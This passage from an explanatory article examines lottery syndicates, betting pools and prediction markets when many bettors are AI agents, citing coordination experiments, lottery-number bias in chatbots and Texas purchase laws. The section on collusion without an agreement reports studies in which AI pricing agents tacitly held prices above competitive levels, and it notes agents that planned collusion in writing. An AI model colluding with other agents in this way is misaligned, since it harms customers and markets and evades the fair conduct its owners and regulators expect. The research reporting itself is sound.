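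The two leading commercial models did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the game that rewarded different choices. Identical agents choosing at random couldn't do that well, so its copies must have had some way to tell themselves apart. The most likely explanation is that the test labeled them Player 1 and Player 2, although Sinishaw and colleagues describe the players' information as symmetric.

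Larger groups had more trouble. In games with four to six agents, the open model DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.51 when the agents had to avoid crowding onto one of two options, and slightly below zero when there were three options. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't run the commercial models in these games because of the cost, so it is unknown whether they would have kept their advantage.

Repeating the game doesn't always solve the problem. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) used the El Farol bar problem, in which people independently decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't too full. Agents gained a point for going when there was room or staying home when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. They played 30 to 100 rounds and saw recent attendance, but they couldn't communicate and didn't know that the other players were AI models.

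With four agents and room for two, the larger models overfilled the bar in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that each decided by coin toss would overfill it 31.25% of the time on average. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in the personalities they gave the agents and in how they added randomness, so size may not explain the gap. The larger models included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old.

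Tossing a coin is also a demanding standard, because the scoring rewards going out more often than that. Suppose each of the other three agents goes with probability p. Going wins if at most one of them goes, and staying home wins if all three go. The two choices are equally good when:

1 − 3p² + p³ = 0

The solution is p ≈ 0.65. Four agents that all followed this strategy would overfill the bar 57% of the time. The smaller models did about as well as these self-interested players who can't coordinate, and only the larger models did clearly worse. A rotation, with agents 1 and 2 going one night and agents 3 and 4 the next, would never overfill the bar.

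### What helps agents choose differently?

Giving each agent a number can be enough for them to coordinate if they also have a rule for using it. Yuan and colleagues tested this with DivvyBench, a set of simple tasks for agents that can't exchange messages. In one task, two copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had ten turns to collect eight coloured balls. If both chose the same ball, neither got it, and they had to try again.

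The agents in the table followed instructions called Theory of Scene. The instructions told each agent to work out from what both could see whether the job needed dividing, put the targets in an order, and take the share that matched its own label. The researchers changed only the labels and the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

| What distinguished the agents | Tasks finished, no randomness | Turns wasted, no randomness | Tasks finished, moderate randomness | Turns wasted, moderate randomness |
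|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 80.5% | 12.7% | 53.1% |
| The labels A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 19.5% |
| The labels Leader and Follower | 100% | 9.3% | 99.3% | 15.4% |

The labels did not help without instructions for dividing the work. In the coloured-ball version, agents called Leader and Follower but given no such instructions finished none of the tasks when the model's answers had no randomness. Both went for the most obvious ball, collided, then moved to the same second choice. Across all versions of the task, with moderate randomness, such agents finished 41%.

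Asking each agent to predict the other's choice raised this to 73%, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time. An agent tends to predict that its copy will make the same first choice it did, so it switches to another option, but the copy switches for the same reason.

Showing the agents the targets in different orders worked much better. When one agent saw the list in reverse, agents without special instructions succeeded 95% of the time, up from 41%, because each tended to start at the top of its own list. Kim and Skiena's proposal for pairing lottery shops uses the same idea.

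Pairing different kinds of agents can also help. When one agent acted on its first choice and the other tried to predict that choice, they finished 74% to 97% of the tasks, depending on which agent used which method.

The number of wasted turns matters more for betting than the number of finished tasks. On DivvyBench, agents that collide can try again, so they can waste a fifth of their turns and still finish. A lottery group usually can't return duplicate tickets, so its agents would need to claim their blocks before spending any money.

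Some models can find a rule for themselves if they get enough attempts. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) arranged agents in a ring and asked each to choose one of two colours, aiming to differ from its neighbours. If all the agents start with the same colour and switch together, they clash again, and this can repeat forever. GPT-4.1 nano made almost no progress. OpenAI's more capable o3 usually escaped the loop by waiting a turn to see whether its neighbours would change first.

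In a smaller test, GPT-5.1 proposed that the agent with the lowest ID number switch and the others stay put. Parsaee and colleagues also copied o3's notes into the instructions of o3-mini, a cheaper model that had always failed on its own. With the notes, o3-mini succeeded in two of three trials. An owner can therefore work out a rule once, perhaps with a strong model, and give it to many cheap agents.

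### Agents with one owner

An owner can avoid this problem by using a formula to assign numbers to each agent. In the lottery example, agent k buys every number from 100(k − 1) + 1 to 100k, so agent 4 buys 301 to 400. The agents don't need to communicate or guess what the others will do. If agent 4 fails, the owner can see from the purchase records that its block is missing and reassign those numbers to another agent.

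This method works just as well for 100 agents as for two, while prediction gets harder as the group grows. In another of Yuan and colleagues' experiments, 100 agents shared a limited resource. In one version, each agent tried to predict the others one by one. Agents named an average of 92 of the other 99, and 48% of their decisions were unusable because the reasoning ran too long or the program couldn't read it.

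The owner still has to check that the agents follow the plan. Ren and colleagues cite a test of tools for diagnosing failures in groups of agents, in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the step that caused the failure only 14.2% of the time. Comparing purchases with a list is much easier, because the owner only has to see whether each ticket is there.

Agents may also hold out too long for a better price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran markets with 11 AI buyers and 11 AI sellers. Six trades would have taken place in each round at the price where supply matched demand. Agents based on GPT-5.4 completed only 2.2 to 3.8 on average, because they kept improving their offers one cent at a time until the round ended.

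This habit would be dangerous in a prediction market with a separate agent buying each outcome. If three agents bought their contracts and the fourth waited for a lower price, the owner could be left with a risky bet on three outcomes. A single program that tracks the cost of the whole set would avoid this. One account can usually buy every contract, so the owner has little reason to divide the job.

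### Agents with different owners

Now suppose the ten lottery agents belong to ten people, who agree to follow the list and share any winnings equally. Each person puts in $100 and expects to gain $26.40 per drawing. If one agent holds the only winning ticket, it collects $2,000 and owes the other nine $1,800.

An agent that kept the money would presumably lose its place in the group, and with it a profit of $26.40 per drawing. It would take 68 drawings for the lost profits to add up to $1,800. If the agent valued each drawing's profit at 95% of the one before, all its future profits would be worth only about $500 to it, so a purely self-interested agent would keep the prize.

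The group would need a binding contract or a common account that receives the prize and divides it automatically. It would also need proof that everyone bought their tickets, since a member could keep the $100 and still claim a share. Human syndicates face the same problems, and faster negotiation doesn't remove them. AI agents also may not do what they agreed to. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that agents often planned in writing to collude and then didn't do it.

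Without an agreement, agents with separate interests tend to take too much of a shared opportunity. Yuan and colleagues scored each of five agents on its own harvest from a common resource, such as a fish stock, that would collapse if they took too much. The resource lasted an average of 27% of the 12 rounds when agents had no special instructions, 32% when they predicted the others' choices, and 85% when they had the Theory of Scene instructions. Predicting the others' choices helped little because the agents expected the others to take a lot and tried to harvest first.

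A large lottery carryover or an underbet horse is also a limited opportunity. To avoid the losses in the earlier racetrack example, the two teams' programs would have to agree on which team bets or how much each stakes.

### Can AI agents collude without an agreement?

AI agents have coordinated in some pricing experiments, where each agent keeps its own profit and can respond to the others' prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), AI agents sold competing products for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents exchanged no messages, but in most tests they could see one another's past prices. Most agents were copies of a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents had instructions to value the next round's profit at 95% of the current round's, while impatient agents counted only the current round's profit.

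| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3%, without settling |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see the other's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simpler learning program | 2% to 8%, without settling |
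| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Two patient agents settled at about $1.80, compared with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.92. In their written reasoning, they often mentioned avoiding a price war. Adding a third seller raised prices further, but collusion weakened with four sellers and failed with five. It also weakened when the agents differed in goals, information or type of program, but not when they differed in model size. Keppo and colleagues ran each version only ten times, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

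High prices and repeated one-cent price cuts aren't enough to show that AI sellers are colluding. Agrawal and colleagues interpreted both as signs of collusion in a 2025 study of double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers. Struski and colleagues question this interpretation because their own agents often failed to reach the competitive price of $2.00. By the last round, average prices were $2.24 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, $2.13 with GPT-5.4 mini and $1.82 with GPT-5.4. One-cent changes were common in all three markets.

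Sellers who collude on price also have an easier task than bettors trying to cover a lottery. The sellers all do the same thing, which copies of a model do naturally, and each is paid by its own customers. Bettors have to choose different tickets, and only the holders of winning tickets are paid.

Sellers can also learn from many rounds of feedback. Keppo and colleagues' two patient agents took an average of 195 rounds to settle on a price. In a lottery with three drawings a week, that many rounds would take 15 months, and the bettors would pay for duplicate tickets until they learned to avoid one another's numbers.

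## What happens when many of the bettors are AI agents?

AI agents that run rival syndicates compete away one another's profit. AI agents that bet as part of the crowd make buying every ticket more profitable if they tend to pick the same numbers, and less profitable if they work together to avoid duplicates.

The examples below use the 1,000-number lottery and, unless stated otherwise, a crowd that buys 1,000 tickets. The returns are original calculations that extend the earlier formula.

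### Rival syndicates

Suppose two syndicates each buy every ticket. The jackpot is now $3,000, and both always hold a winning ticket. Each collects $1,500 if nobody in the crowd has the winning number, $1,000 if one person does and $750 if two people do. The average is $1,104 on a $1,000 stake.

| Syndicates that buy every ticket | Return for each, no take | Return for each, 10% take | Break-even take |
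|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +26% | +14% | 20.9% |
| 2 | +10% | −1% | 9.4% |
| 3 | +6% | −5% | 5.4% |

With no take, the syndicates' combined profit falls from $264 with one syndicate to $207 with two and $171 with three. Each syndicate claims a share of the same gaps in the crowd's tickets, and adding syndicates doesn't create more gaps.

With a 10% take, a syndicate expects to make $138 if it is alone and to lose $7 if a rival also buys every ticket. Two copies of one AI model that make the same calculation for the same jackpot will probably reach the same decision. Both will buy and expect to lose money if each assumes it is alone, but they may both stay out if each realises that the other is reasoning the same way, and then neither makes the $138 that a lone buyer would expect.

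The two agents could each toss a coin to decide whether to buy, which would earn each an average of $33 per drawing. But an agent that knew its rival was tossing a coin could expect $65 by always buying. Self-interested agents would therefore buy more and more often, until each bought about 95% of the time and expected to make nothing. If they took turns, each would average $69 per drawing, but they would need a way to decide who goes first.

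Mistakes cost more when the profit depends on a carryover. In the earlier example with a 50% take and an $800 carryover, a syndicate expects to gain 14% if it is the only one to buy, but if two buy, each expects to lose 15%. Two self-interested agents that decided at random whether to buy would each do so about 47% of the time. Both would buy in 22% of drawings, and neither would buy in 28%.

### Which numbers do people and AI models choose?

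AI agents could also be part of the crowd, either because they buy tickets for their owners or because people ask chatbots for numbers. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested six models, which kept returning the same few tickets. Each model received 200 requests for six numbers from 1 to 49, in four wordings. The table shows each model's 50 answers to "Pick six lottery numbers between 1 and 49," the wording closest to what a player might type.

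| Model | Different tickets in 50 answers | Share of answers on the commonest ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10 | 64% |
| Mistral Large | 2 | 66% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 9 | 68% |
| Grok 4.5 | 9 | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 96% |

There are almost 14 million possible tickets, so 200 truly random picks would contain a repeat only about once in 700 tries. The wording of the request made a large difference for some models. Grok 4.5 gave its most common ticket 8% of the time when asked for random numbers with no mention of a lottery.

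Different models can also produce the same ticket most often. Across all four wordings, the most common ticket from both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5 was 7, 14, 23, 31, 42 and 48. Every model's most common ticket had 7 as its lowest number, and none of these tickets contained 1, 49 or a multiple of ten.

The training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot seems to strengthen such habits. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that open models assign to each number, which avoids sampling noise. In all 15 pairs of models, the chatbot version chose less evenly than the raw version. Raw models gave multiples of ten about as much probability as an even spread would, while chatbot versions gave them at most 12% of that amount. Raw models already tended to avoid the lowest and highest numbers, and chatbot versions almost never chose them.

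People and chatbots both favour certain numbers. In surveys that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 people who had to name a digit chose 7. Chatbot models asked for a number from 1 to 10 also chose 7 most often in 28 of Ansari's 33 tests. Their favourites varied more when the range was larger.

Moffitt and Ziemba describe two older studies of lottery players. In 1980, the statistician Herman Chernoff found that players of a Massachusetts numbers game neglected numbers ending in 0 or 9. Ziemba and colleagues found that players of the Canadian 6/49 neglected 1, 10, 20 and 30, as well as high numbers, which were unpopular partly because people picked birthdays. They thought the ticket's layout contributed, because most players fill it in with their right hand. Ziemba later found that these preferences had weakened, which suggests that players had learned a little.

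AI models avoid round numbers, as people do, but they don't favor birthdays as people do. In Żatuchin's test, 64% to 68% of the numbers the models picked were from 1 to 31, compared with 63% for random picks. A syndicate looking for combinations that few others had picked would therefore find different ones if the other players used chatbots than if they chose for themselves.

Favourites may also vary by language. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six older models for random numbers in seven languages and found significant differences between languages and between models. Letting a model reason first didn't prevent favourites. DeepSeek-R1 considered dice, coin flips and the digits of pi, and sometimes went through about 40 candidates for a single answer, but usually ended up with similar numbers.

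### How much does clustering help a syndicate?

Suppose part of the crowd picks at random from ten favourite numbers, and everyone else picks from all 1,000. One syndicate buys every ticket.

| Share of the crowd that picks from the ten favourites | Numbers with no crowd ticket, on average | Syndicate's return, no take | Break-even take |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | +26% | 21% |
| 10% | 403 | +31% | 24% |
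| 25% | 468 | +39% | 28% |
| 50% | 600 | +56% | 36% |
| Everyone | 990 | +98% | 49% |

When half the crowd picks the ten favourite numbers, each of them has about 50 tickets on it. The syndicate wins very little if one of them comes up, but this happens in only 1% of drawings. In the other 99%, it competes only with the 500 people who spread their tickets over the whole range, while the jackpot still includes everyone's money. The break-even take rises to 36%, which is above the average for American state lotteries but well below Powerball's 50%.

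A person who asks a chatbot for lottery numbers may join such a cluster. If 1,000 people asked GPT-5.6 Luna in the wording above and its answers followed the same pattern, about 960 of them would hold tickets with the same numbers. If those numbers won a $5 million jackpot, they would split it and get about $5,200 each.

Nobody seems to have measured how many players do this. The test also may not reflect what ordinary users see, because Żatuchin sent the requests directly to the companies' servers with default settings and couldn't rule out that some servers had reused earlier answers. A chatbot that can run code could use a proper random number generator instead.

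In a large lottery, the effect would be small unless chatbot users bought a large fraction of the tickets. In the earlier 6/49 example with 10 million crowd tickets, moving 5% of them to a few combinations that chatbots favour would raise the syndicate's average share of the jackpot from 71% to only about 73%.

### A crowd that avoids duplicates

AI agents could also help the crowd. Suppose every player's agent checks a shared list of sold numbers before buying and chooses a number with the fewest tickets. If 1,000 players do this, they cover each number once. As noted earlier, this reduces the syndicate's expected profit to zero.

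With other crowd sizes, avoiding duplicates doesn't always remove the whole advantage.

| Crowd tickets | Syndicate's return if the crowd picks at random | Syndicate's return if the crowd spreads its tickets evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | +18.0% | +12.5% |
| 1,000 | +26.4% | 0% |
| 1,500 | +29.5% | +4.2% |
| 2,000 | +29.7% | 0% |

Even if 500 players all choose different numbers, they leave half of the 1,000 numbers uncovered. The syndicate therefore collects the whole $1,500 jackpot half the time and $750 otherwise, an average of $1,125. It gains nothing only when the crowd's tickets are spread evenly across all the numbers.

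Each player has a selfish reason to use the list. Suppose the syndicate has bought every number and the jackpot is $2,000. A ticket is worth $1 on average if only the syndicate holds the same number, but 67 cents if one other player holds it too. Players also benefit from reporting their own purchases, because others will then avoid those numbers. This makes the list easier to sustain than an agreement to share winnings, in which the winner is better off keeping the money.

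If everyone joined the list, including the syndicate, nobody would be left to profit from. Moffitt and Ziemba point out that the players would form one large syndicate with no expected gain. In a lottery with a take, they would share the loss.

### Do AI agents avoid one another without a list?

The experiments in the previous section showed that agents often fail to divide a task when they can't communicate. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models with 301 people on the same problem. Participants answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. Some earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, some earned a reward for giving a different answer, and some had no reason to do either. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

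| Goal | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Same answer | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Different answers | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models responded to the goal, and their written reasoning usually described the right strategy of picking something obscure, but copies tended to pick the same obscure thing. Their 27% chance of agreement is the same as for two players choosing at random from about four options, while people did as well as if they had chosen from 25 options.

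When rewarded for giving different answers, copies of Gemma 3 27B still gave the same answer 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 did so 11% of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered agreement by only 2 percentage points. Raising the temperature helped the models give different answers, but people still did better.

When Ballestero and colleagues instead asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. They collected the main data in November 2025, so newer models may also be better at avoiding matching answers.

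### Does a better model help if everyone has it?

In the minority game, players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Bettors looking for an underbet horse face a similar problem, because the horse stops being a good bet once too many people back it. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) ran the game with 11 AI agents, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest using a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Winners gained a point and losers lost one. The agents saw which side had won each of the last three rounds.

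| Agents using the stronger model | Their average score per round | Weaker agents' average score per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

Average scores are negative because at most five of the 11 players can win. If everyone tossed a coin, each would average −0.25. One copy of the stronger model beat that average, although its result varied a lot between runs. Two or three copies had no advantage. Six did much worse than the weaker agents, and when all 11 players were copies, they did worse than coin-tossers.

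Chong and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Given the recent results, a weaker agent leans slightly towards one side, which it chooses with probability ½ + ε. A stronger agent notices and chooses the other side with probability q. The two groups' pulls balance when the stronger agents make up this share of the players:

f* = 2ε ÷ (2ε + 2q − 1)

With the experiment's estimates of ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, the threshold share is 14%, or between one and two agents out of 11. Above that share, the stronger agents become the crowd they are trying to avoid. They could still come out ahead by choosing differently from one another, but they mostly made the same choices.

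The model may overstate how much the stronger agents responded to the other players. They went against the weaker agents' lean in only 54% of their choices, so they may have shared a habit that had little to do with the other players. A large group with any shared habit will tend to be on the crowded side.

Giving every agent a private random number didn't restore the advantage. The agents could have used the number to randomize their choices, but few of their choices seemed to follow it. The experiment was a small pilot with one pair of models and one to three runs of each version, so the reversal with six agents is better supported than the exact point where the advantage disappeared.

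### When AI traders make the same mistake

Independent errors tend to cancel out in a large group, but shared errors don't. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply a standard formula to the part of each trader's behaviour that doesn't move the price towards its true value. If there are N traders, σ² is the variance of this part for a single trader and ρ is the average correlation between traders, the variance of the group's average is:

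(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second doesn't. In a test of seven models on 64 trading decisions, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below about 0.010 for a group of any size.

More capable models were more strongly correlated with one another, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. The 21 pairs compared are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from only seven models.

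Ross and colleagues then ran a simulated market in an asset whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. AI traders that received an accurate estimate of the value kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did, and the price became more accurate as more AI traders took part. But when every trader also received eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high, markets made up entirely of AI agents had average pricing errors five to seven times as large as markets with only random traders.

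In a prediction market, an error like this wouldn't make buying every outcome profitable. If AI traders pushed a contract from 50 to 70 cents for no good reason, the opposite contract would normally fall to 30 cents, and buying both contracts would still cost $1. Someone could profit by buying the 30-cent contract, but would have to know that the AI traders were wrong.

In a pari-mutuel pool, by contrast, clustered bets make the payouts less accurate even if the bettors are right on average. In the earlier example of an eight-horse race with 10,000 independent bets, a bettor who covered every horse in proportion to its chances gained only 0.07% before the take. If the 10,000 bettors instead copy 100 AI agents, with 100 bettors per agent, the pool is as uneven as one with 100 independent bets. The gain rises to about 8%, by an original calculation for eight evenly matched horses.

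A take of 15% would turn that into a loss. But the example shows that a pool with thousands of bettors can still have large gaps if most of them rely on a few sources of advice.

### A betting pool made up of AI agents

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a pari-mutuel pool in which every bettor was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8. Three coin flips decided each round, giving eight possible outcomes. Each agent received a clue and divided its money among the outcomes. The pool took no cut of the bets, and Qian published predictions of the results before running the experiment.

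In one version, three agents saw the result of the same coin flip. The first always saw the correct result, the second saw the wrong one 10% of the time, and the third 25% of the time. After 40 rounds, the first agent held at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs.

This follows from how a shared pool pays out. If the pool has no take, an agent's wealth is multiplied each round by the fraction of its wealth that it bet on the winner, divided by the fraction of all the money in the pool that was bet on the winner. The divisor is the same for every agent, so changes in the agents' wealth relative to one another depend only on their own stakes.

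Suppose the first two agents bet according to their beliefs. The first puts 25% of its money on each of the four outcomes that fit its clue. The second puts 22.5% on each outcome that fits what it saw and 2.5% on each of the others. In nine rounds out of ten, the ratio of the first agent's wealth to the second's grows by 11%. In the other round, when the second agent has seen the wrong result, the ratio grows tenfold. After 40 typical rounds, it would have grown more than 400,000-fold.

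Covering every outcome is a poor strategy in such a pool. An agent that spread its money evenly would have 12.5% of it on the winner each round, while the best-informed agent would have 25%, so its wealth relative to that agent's would halve every round. A lottery syndicate doesn't face this problem, because nobody has useful information about the draw.

Another version tested clones by giving two agents the same clue and a third agent a different one. The clones should have ended with equal wealth, but did so in only two of the four runs that produced a usable result. They tended to bet everything on a narrow set of outcomes, so if their choices differed in a single round, one could lose all its money and never recover. An owner who ran several copies of an agent to spread risk would need to limit each copy's bets.

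Qian also measured how much agents could gain from pooling information. In one test, the first agent's clue was a random coin flip, and the second agent's clue showed whether that flip matched the coin they were betting on. Each clue was worthless alone, but together they revealed the answer. When an agent saw both clues, betting on its reported beliefs at fair odds would have multiplied its money by about 1.86 per round, close to the maximum of 2. When the clues were useful separately, an extra clue generally helped no more when added to a larger set of clues than to a smaller one.

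This result shows the value of shared information, but doesn't show that agents with different owners would share it. Qian gave all the clues to one agent, so no negotiation took place. The experiment was also very small, used a single model, and had no bettors joining or leaving.

The fifth run with clones had no usable result because the pool had no winner. None of the three AI agents had bet on the outcome that occurred, even though the pool had only eight outcomes. Anyone with a small bet on that outcome would have collected all the money.

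## Which rules stop a coordinated bettor?

Rules that change how a game issues tickets or pays prizes can make buying every outcome unprofitable, however many accounts the bettor uses. Purchase limits and identity checks make the scheme slower and more expensive, but they can't stop separate people from following one plan. Prediction markets generally allow traders to cover every outcome but ban deceptive trading.

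### A higher take or a smaller carryover

A higher take reduces a syndicate's return no matter how it buys its tickets, but it also reduces ordinary players' prizes in every drawing. For the 2013 version of the Canadian 6/49, Moffitt and Ziemba calculated the effect of raising the take from 60% to 65%. With 6.7 million crowd tickets, the break-even carryover would have risen from $33.5 million to $36.4 million, and a syndicate could have waited for a larger carryover. Ordinary players spent about $18 million per drawing, so the change would have cost them about $900,000 in prizes twice a week.

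A cap on the carryover can block the strategy. In the 1,000-number lottery with a 50% take and 1,000 crowd tickets, a syndicate needs a carryover of $582 to break even. With a cap of $500, it would expect to lose about 5%. With a 50% take, capping the carryover at half the cost of buying every ticket would prevent an expected profit against a random crowd of any size, according to the earlier return formula. The cap would have to be lower if the crowd favoured certain numbers.

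The lottery must also decide what to do with the money above the cap. Massachusetts moved it into the smaller prizes, which created the opportunity the MIT group exploited. A lottery could instead keep the surplus to start later jackpots.

Capping the jackpot at half the cost of buying every ticket would eliminate the giant jackpots that attract many players. In Powerball, the cap would be about $292 million, which would have ruled out the December 2025 jackpot, with its cash value of $735.3 million.

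Moffitt and Ziemba rate several design features on whether they attract players and whether they discourage syndicates. Only free plays rate well on both, because players like winning them but they are worth little to a syndicate.

### Limits on buying tickets

Texas responded to the 2023 purchase by making tickets harder to buy in bulk. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 3070* (2025) makes it a crime to sell one person more than 100 lottery tickets in a single transaction. Players must buy in person at a licensed shop during its normal business hours. A shop can have no more than five ticket-printing machines unless the regulator sets a different limit. The law also bans buying tickets by phone or online and bans couriers from taking such orders for pay.

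The 100-ticket limit applies to each transaction, not to each person. The Texas Lottery's *100 Tickets Per Transaction* (2025), a guide for shops, tells them to complete one sale and take payment before starting another. A buyer could therefore pay for 100 tickets and then ask for 100 more. The guide also confirms that one ticket can carry several plays.

With one combination per ticket and 100 tickets per transaction, covering all 25.8 million combinations would take about 258,000 transactions. At the printing speed assumed earlier, a group would need more than 40 shops, each running five terminals for 12 hours a day, to finish in three days, whereas four shops were enough in 2023. Stopping to pay for each transaction would slow the group down, but putting several combinations on each ticket would speed it up.

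AI agents could plan the routes and give each buyer a list, but people would still have to buy the tickets at the counters. The in-person rule is therefore a better defence against software than the ticket limit. If a state sold tickets online with only a limit per transaction, a program could place thousands of small orders.

A separate Texas law, *S.B. No. 1346* (2025), targets full cover itself. Since September 2025, it has barred shops from knowingly selling to "one or more persons attempting to purchase all or substantially all" of the possible winning tickets. A seller that breaks this rule loses its licence at every location and can't apply for another for a year.

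The law covers groups, so a syndicate can't avoid it just by dividing the order among its members. But it applies only if a shop knows about the plan, and a shop that sells 1% of the combinations may not. The law also doesn't define "substantially all". In the 1,000-number lottery, a syndicate with 750 numbers could still expect to earn 10.6%.

Ordinary players could no longer order tickets through couriers, which accounted for an estimated $173 million in lotto sales in the 2023 fiscal year, according to KERA News. Kristen Moriarty, the courier customer who won the $83.5 million jackpot in February 2025, also had to wait more than five months for her money while the state investigated. She sued, and the lottery agreed to pay her $45.8 million before tax, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Lottery to pay winner of $83.5M jackpot*.

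Texas lawmakers considered abolishing the lottery, which would have been the surest defence. They kept it because they couldn't replace the $2 billion a year it provides for public education, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Lottery Commission to be disbanded as state game gets new restrictions*.

### Tickets without duplicates

A lottery can also reduce a syndicate's profit by helping the other players. Its terminals can draw random tickets from a shared list and not repeat one until they have used the whole list.

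The benefit depends on how many players accept machine-picked numbers. The following original calculation uses the 1,000-number lottery with 1,000 crowd tickets and no take or carryover. In the middle two rows, players pick their own numbers at random on 300 of those tickets, roughly the same share as in Powerball.

| How the crowd gets its tickets | Syndicate's expected return | Chance of no winner without the syndicate |
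|---|---|---|
| All random, with duplicates allowed | +26% | 37% |
| 300 chosen by players, 700 from a list without duplicates | +15% | 22% |
| 300 chosen by players, 700 then placed on the numbers with the fewest tickets | +3% | 4% |
| All from a list without duplicates | 0% | 0% |

The rule in the second row still leaves a large profit because the machine avoids only its own earlier picks. In the third, the lottery assigns the machine-picked numbers only after sales close, so it can fill most of the gaps the other players left. Players would then have to wait to learn their numbers.

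A syndicate can still profit from a large enough carryover when the crowd avoids duplicate tickets. With a 50% take and 1,000 crowd tickets, eliminating duplicates within the crowd would raise the syndicate's break-even carryover from $582 to $1,000. With 500 crowd tickets, it would rise only from about $521 to $583, because half the numbers would still have no crowd ticket.

A stricter version would give every buyer, including a syndicate, the next unused number on a shuffled list. Nobody could choose a number, and each number would have only one owner. A thousand tickets would return no more per dollar than a single ticket in the same drawing.

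These designs work equally well whether a bettor uses one account or a thousand, because the operator doesn't need to know who is buying. They would hurt players less than a higher take would, since the lottery would return just as much in prizes. But there would be fewer rollovers and smaller record jackpots, and under the stricter version players could no longer pick numbers such as a birthday. An operator that relies on huge jackpots for publicity has little reason to adopt these designs.

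### Fixed prizes

If every winning ticket pays a fixed amount, a syndicate gains nothing when other bettors leave a number unplayed. Suppose the 1,000-number lottery pays $500 for each winning $1 ticket. A syndicate that buys one ticket for each number spends $1,000 and collects $500, so it always loses half its money. It could profit only if the prize were more than $1,000, and then the profit would be certain.

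The operator takes on the risk that many people will win at once. If 1,000 people buy random tickets, the lottery collects $1,000 and pays out $500 on average. But in 8% of drawings, at least three people win and the lottery owes $1,500 or more.

Popular numbers make this risk much worse. In the earlier chatbot example, about 960 people had the same combination. If the lottery had promised each of them $5 million, it would have owed about $4.8 billion. It could limit its losses by refusing further bets on a number that had become too popular, but then some players couldn't buy the ticket they wanted.

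Fixed payouts can also be too generous. Moffitt and Ziemba describe a 1987 promotion in which British Columbia's lottery gave away unclaimed prize money. A $1 ticket returned an average of 38.5 cents, but the lottery sold six for $1, so each dollar spent returned an average of $2.31. Ziemba and his colleagues bought about 13,000 combinations and made a good profit without covering every outcome. They also spent hours buying the tickets and finding the winners.

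A prediction market avoids most of this risk. On an order book, traders fund each other's payouts. Hanson's automated market maker can lose only a limited amount, which is $69 when b = 100 and there are two outcomes that start at 50 cents each.

### Identity checks

A limit on purchases is much stronger if it applies to each person rather than each transaction. If Texas allowed each person only 100 single-play tickets per drawing, a group would need about 258,000 people to cover every combination. Under the current limit, a few hundred people could do it through repeated transactions. But a limit per person would require the lottery to record every customer's identity, even for a single ticket bought with cash.

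Checking only the winners comes too late to prevent a bulk purchase. Texas lets winners claim jackpots anonymously, and the 2023 prize went to a company, Rook TX, according to Fortune (2025). The state's new sales law requires officials to verify a winner's tax form before paying. That helps them trace the money, but a syndicate willing to identify itself could still collect.

Without a purchase limit, restricting each person to one account makes little difference in a betting pool. The payout depends on how much a bettor stakes on each outcome, so ten accounts betting $100 each earn the same total as one account that places the same $1,000 of bets.

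*The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan, 2016) defines a similar property, sybilproofness, for contests in which people stake money on forecasts. A contest is sybilproof if people who make the same forecast can't change their total profit, or anyone else's, by merging accounts, creating fake ones or moving stakes between them.

The Brier betting scheme described earlier has this property. If a contest instead paid every account a full score regardless of its stake, a forecaster could double their payment by opening a second account.

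Sybilproofness doesn't prevent collusion between people with different forecasts. In the earlier Brier betting example, A and B together lose $2.67 to C if they report honestly. If they agree to report 70%, they match C's forecast and break even. A and B are two people with one account each, so an identity check wouldn't detect the collusion. AI agents with different owners could make the same agreement.

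### Conduct rules in prediction markets

Buying a complete set of contracts is ordinary arbitrage, and exchanges usually allow it. The trader accepts offers others have posted, and the purchases help correct inconsistent prices.

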